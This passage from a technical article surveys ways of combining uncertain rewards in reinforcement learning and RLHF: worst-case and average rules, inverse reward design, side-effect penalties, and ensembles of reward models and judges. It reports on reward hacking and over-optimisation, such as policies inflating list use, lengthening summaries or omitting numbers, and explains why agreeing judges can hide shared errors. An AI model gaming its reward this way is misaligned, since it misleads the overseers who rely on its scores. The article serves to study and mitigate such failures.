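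If every reward ranks a bad action above a good one, the average and the worst case must do so too, however many rewards there are. The spread must therefore include a reward that penalises the mistake. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, this means that at least one set of weights w must satisfy

w · (φ(bad) − φ(good)) < 0

If the two actions have the same feature totals, no weights can satisfy this, much as no weight on the red-light penalty could close the loophole in Tartu.

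One reward model that ranks the good action higher may still not be enough. Suppose a fourth model gives the good action 0.8 and bad action B only 0.5. Choosing by the worst case now rules out B, but choosing by the average still selects it, with a score of 0.8175. Even B's penalised score, 0.8005, is slightly above 0.8. The average would rule out B only if the fourth model scored it below 0.43.

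The worst-case rule also guarantees a minimum true value for the chosen action if, for every action, at least one model gives a score no higher than the true value. An action's lowest score is then never an overestimate, so the chosen action's true value is at least its lowest score. In the table, the rule chooses bad action B, whose lowest score is 0.90, but the guarantee doesn't apply because all three models overestimate B.

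Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula:

R̃(a) = −β log [ (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−Rᵢ(a)/β) ]

The full formula describes an adversary who can shift belief towards the models with low scores, subject to a penalty scaled by β. A very large β gives the average score, and a β close to zero gives the worst case. The penalised average, with λ = 1/(2β), approximates this formula and is exact when the scores follow a bell curve. For other distributions, it can be too low. For bad action A with β = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.28, while the approximation gives −0.13, which is lower than any of the three models' scores.

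Reversing both minus signs gives a formula that Hahami and colleagues derive from a standard Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty. This formula raises an action's score when the models disagree, so bad action A would get 0.89 and beat the good action. So uncertainty about the reward doesn't make a policy cautious unless the designer also chooses a pessimistic rule.

### The written reward as evidence

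Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive the spread of rewards from the way designers work. A designer usually checks a reward in a few environments, so the reward is good evidence of what she wants there and poor evidence of what she wants elsewhere. If w̃ is the set of weights she wrote and w the set she should have written, they assume

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

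where φ̃ is the list of feature totals that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible w. Suppose training included grass and dirt but no lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour, so her reward provides no information about it, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

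The robot then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and plans for the worst of them. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes eight steps and avoids the lava. With sampled lava weights of −10, 0 and 10, the short route earns −14, −4 or 6, and the detour always earns −8. The robot takes the detour because the short route could earn as little as −14. A robot that maximised the average reward would cross the lava, since the short route averages −4.

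Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In one version, the robot could detect lava but the designer had never considered it. In another, two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one classified lava as the target and the other as grass. In both versions, the cautious robot entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

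In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 noisy measurements of each square, and its reward came from examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The method still worked well when the reward used the measurements directly. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as one of the three known terrains, because the labels discarded most of the evidence that lava was something new.

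Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer shifts the features so that one route always scores zero, the robot chooses another route only if that route scores above zero under every sampled reward. This shift has no such effect when the robot maximises an average. In Lavaland, the best reference point was the average behaviour from training, which makes the robot prefer routes like the ones it was trained on.

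The method has the same requirement as the three reward models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it can't be expected to work unless the initial range of rewards includes something close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as colour values, for example, there might be no weighted sum of those values that penalised only lava. They also point out that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things. If the unknown square in the example had been gold worth 10, the robot would have scored 14 points fewer by taking the detour.

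### A set of policies for the worst reward

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, take the other approach and store several policies. They look for the set Π that solves

maximise over Π: min over w of [ max over π in Π of w·ψ(π) ]

where ψ(π) is the policy's expected feature totals, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w can be any set of weights with a length of at most 1. Their algorithm builds the set one policy at a time.

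1. Train a policy on a random set of weights.
2. Find the weights under which the best policy in the set does worst.
3. Train a new policy on those weights.
4. Add it if it does better there than every stored policy, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each added policy strictly improves the worst case. Step 2 is a simple optimisation problem that costs little compared with training a policy.

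Zahavy and colleagues compared their method with training on random weights and with training on one feature at a time, in a grid world with several types of item to collect or avoid. They scored each set of policies on 500 random rewards. Their method needed four policies to reach an average value of 0.1, while the other two needed seven and nine. It did better on this average even though it was designed for the worst case. It also produced visibly different movements and postures on six simulated bodies, including a walker and a one-legged hopper.

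A diverse set of policies can still score badly in the worst case. If the agent is always in exactly one of d kinds of state, the feature totals of every policy add up to 1. An adversary can penalise every kind of state equally by setting every weight to −1/√d. Every policy then scores −1/√d, or about −0.45 with five features, so no set of policies can do better. A worst-case guarantee is only useful if the designer first excludes rewards that nobody could have meant.

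The method doesn't protect against a wrong reward, because the agent first sees the reward weights w from the formula at test time, then uses them to choose a policy. If the weights are wrong, the agent will pick the policy that best fits them, and a larger set of policies may contain one that fits them even better.

### Random goals that limit side effects

Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), uses random rewards that aren't meant as guesses at the true one. They measure whether an action changes what the agent could achieve later. The agent trains on

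r(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

where Qᵢ is the return the agent could expect if it took the action and then pursued the i-th random goal. Suppose a shortcut through a greenhouse earns the delivery robot 10 but changes the attainable returns for two random goals by 4 and 2, because broken pots can't be put back. With λ at 1, the shortcut is worth 7, so a longer route that earns 8 and changes nothing is better. Nobody had to list pots in the reward.

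Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method on four tasks from SafeLife, a set of large, changing worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Earlier experiments in small grid worlds had used many random rewards, but here a single auxiliary reward was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects, with modest overhead. However, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this auxiliary reward as learned without supervision, so the result doesn't show that just any random reward would work.

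Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that avoids such side effects keeps the true goal attainable, which gives designers time to correct the reward. This protects against only some wrong rewards. A robot that drives in circles to collect points may remain just as able to pursue other goals, and so receive almost no penalty. The penalty also works only if the random goal depends on whatever the agent might damage. If breaking a pot does not change any return the agent could earn from that goal, the penalty is zero.

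### Ensembles of learned reward models

Most recent work on combining rewards concerns language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to score highly under it. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Researchers combine several reward models into an ensemble in the hope that the models make different errors.

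In their 2023 experiments, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judges. Five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, were trained on its preferences. In half of the experiments, a random quarter of the preference labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among people. The policy then either picked the best of up to 12,500 answers or trained with PPO.

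With clean labels, using an ensemble to pick the best answer raised the final quality by about 30 per cent over using a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was 70 to 75 per cent. Averaging the rewards led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, but the worst-case and penalised rules did not. With PPO, the worst-case and penalised rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

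These conditions suited ensembles because random label errors follow no pattern, so different models are less likely to learn the same mistake from them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They also trained the underlying language model from scratch five times and made five reward models from each version, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared all their early training with ensembles whose members did not.

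On a summarisation task, a larger reward model compared each policy's summaries with those from before optimisation. It rated the new summaries better 85.3 per cent of the time when the policy was optimised against a single reward model, 87.3 per cent against an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent against an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Averaging the members' rewards was usually among the best ways to combine them, and taking the lowest reward was generally worse. This differs from what Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels, so the best way to combine rewards seems to depend on the kind of error.

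Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for errors that every member shared, and found several.

- In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, although only about 8 per cent of the answers people had compared were lists.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids errors by saying less.

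Each of these is a real example of bad action B. The ensemble drifted in the same direction as its members because they all scored the behaviour highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give usefully different scores to answers similar to those in their training data, but extrapolate in the same way to answers far outside it. Optimisation pushes the policy towards answers far outside the training data.

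### Why agreement can hide an error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much an ensemble can help. If J judges have errors with equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² [ 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J ]

Five judges with independent errors reduce the variance by 80 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it by 40 per cent, and adding more judges can't reduce it by more than half. Stored gaits had a similar limit when a single fault could disable all of them. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

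They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error, so lowering the true quality and raising every judge's error by the same amount would leave all the scores unchanged. Scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.92 could come from an excellent answer or a terrible one. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share.

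Any method that relies on disagreement has this problem. For example, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where an ensemble disagrees or where human ratings vary widely. That should help with bad action A, but it leaves the reward for B almost unchanged unless the human ratings vary.

Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on a small language model's answers to school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of problems for which they chose a correct answer by 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of five other ways of combining their scores, including taking the worst case and penalising uncertainty, did detectably better than a plain average. With the average, the judges chose a correct answer for 10 per cent of the test problems,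 although about 37 per cent had a correct answer among the attempts. The test covers one task and a model that rarely answered correctly, so it provides little evidence about larger systems.

### What caution costs

Under the worst-case rule, a low score from any single reward model is enough to reject an action. Suppose each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly scoring an excellent action below a mediocre one. The chance that at least one model makes this mistake is 41 per cent with five models and 88 per cent with 20. A wider spread makes it more likely that some reward penalises a mistake, but also that some reward penalises a good action. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case rule can lower performance for this reason. Averaging the rewards reduces the influence of any one model, whether that model is right or wrong.

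Ensembles also take more computing. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that take less, in which several small scoring layers share one network. But the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members are more likely to share errors when they share more of their training.

Caution at one stage of training may make a later stage less safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, contrary to a common assumption, keeping a language model closer to its starting behaviour in training on fixed data does not make it safer when it later learns from new answers, if reward hacking comes from answers unlike the training data. This kind of caution limits how far the policy moves, which is different from taking the lowest of several rewards.

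### Testing for a shared mistake

Good accuracy on ordinary data doesn't show that a spread of rewards is wide enough. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but they disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation produced. A designer could test for shared mistakes in four steps.

1. Optimise a policy hard against the combined reward, and look for anything that has changed sharply, such as the length of answers or the number of lists.
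2. Have someone or something outside the ensemble judge a sample of the results. This could be a person, a proof checker or a measured outcome.
3. For each confirmed mistake, check whether any reward in the spread scores it below an acceptable alternative.
4. If none does, add a new feature or a new source of data, then optimise again and look for new mistakes.

The outside judge has to be independent. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was a language model that had not seen the preference data than when it was trained on the same data as the ensemble. A judge from a different model family can still be unreliable. Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality there.

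A designer must check many results to find a rare mistake. If 300 randomly chosen results contain no shared mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That figure applies only to the policy that produced the results, and further training can lead to mistakes that were not in the sample.
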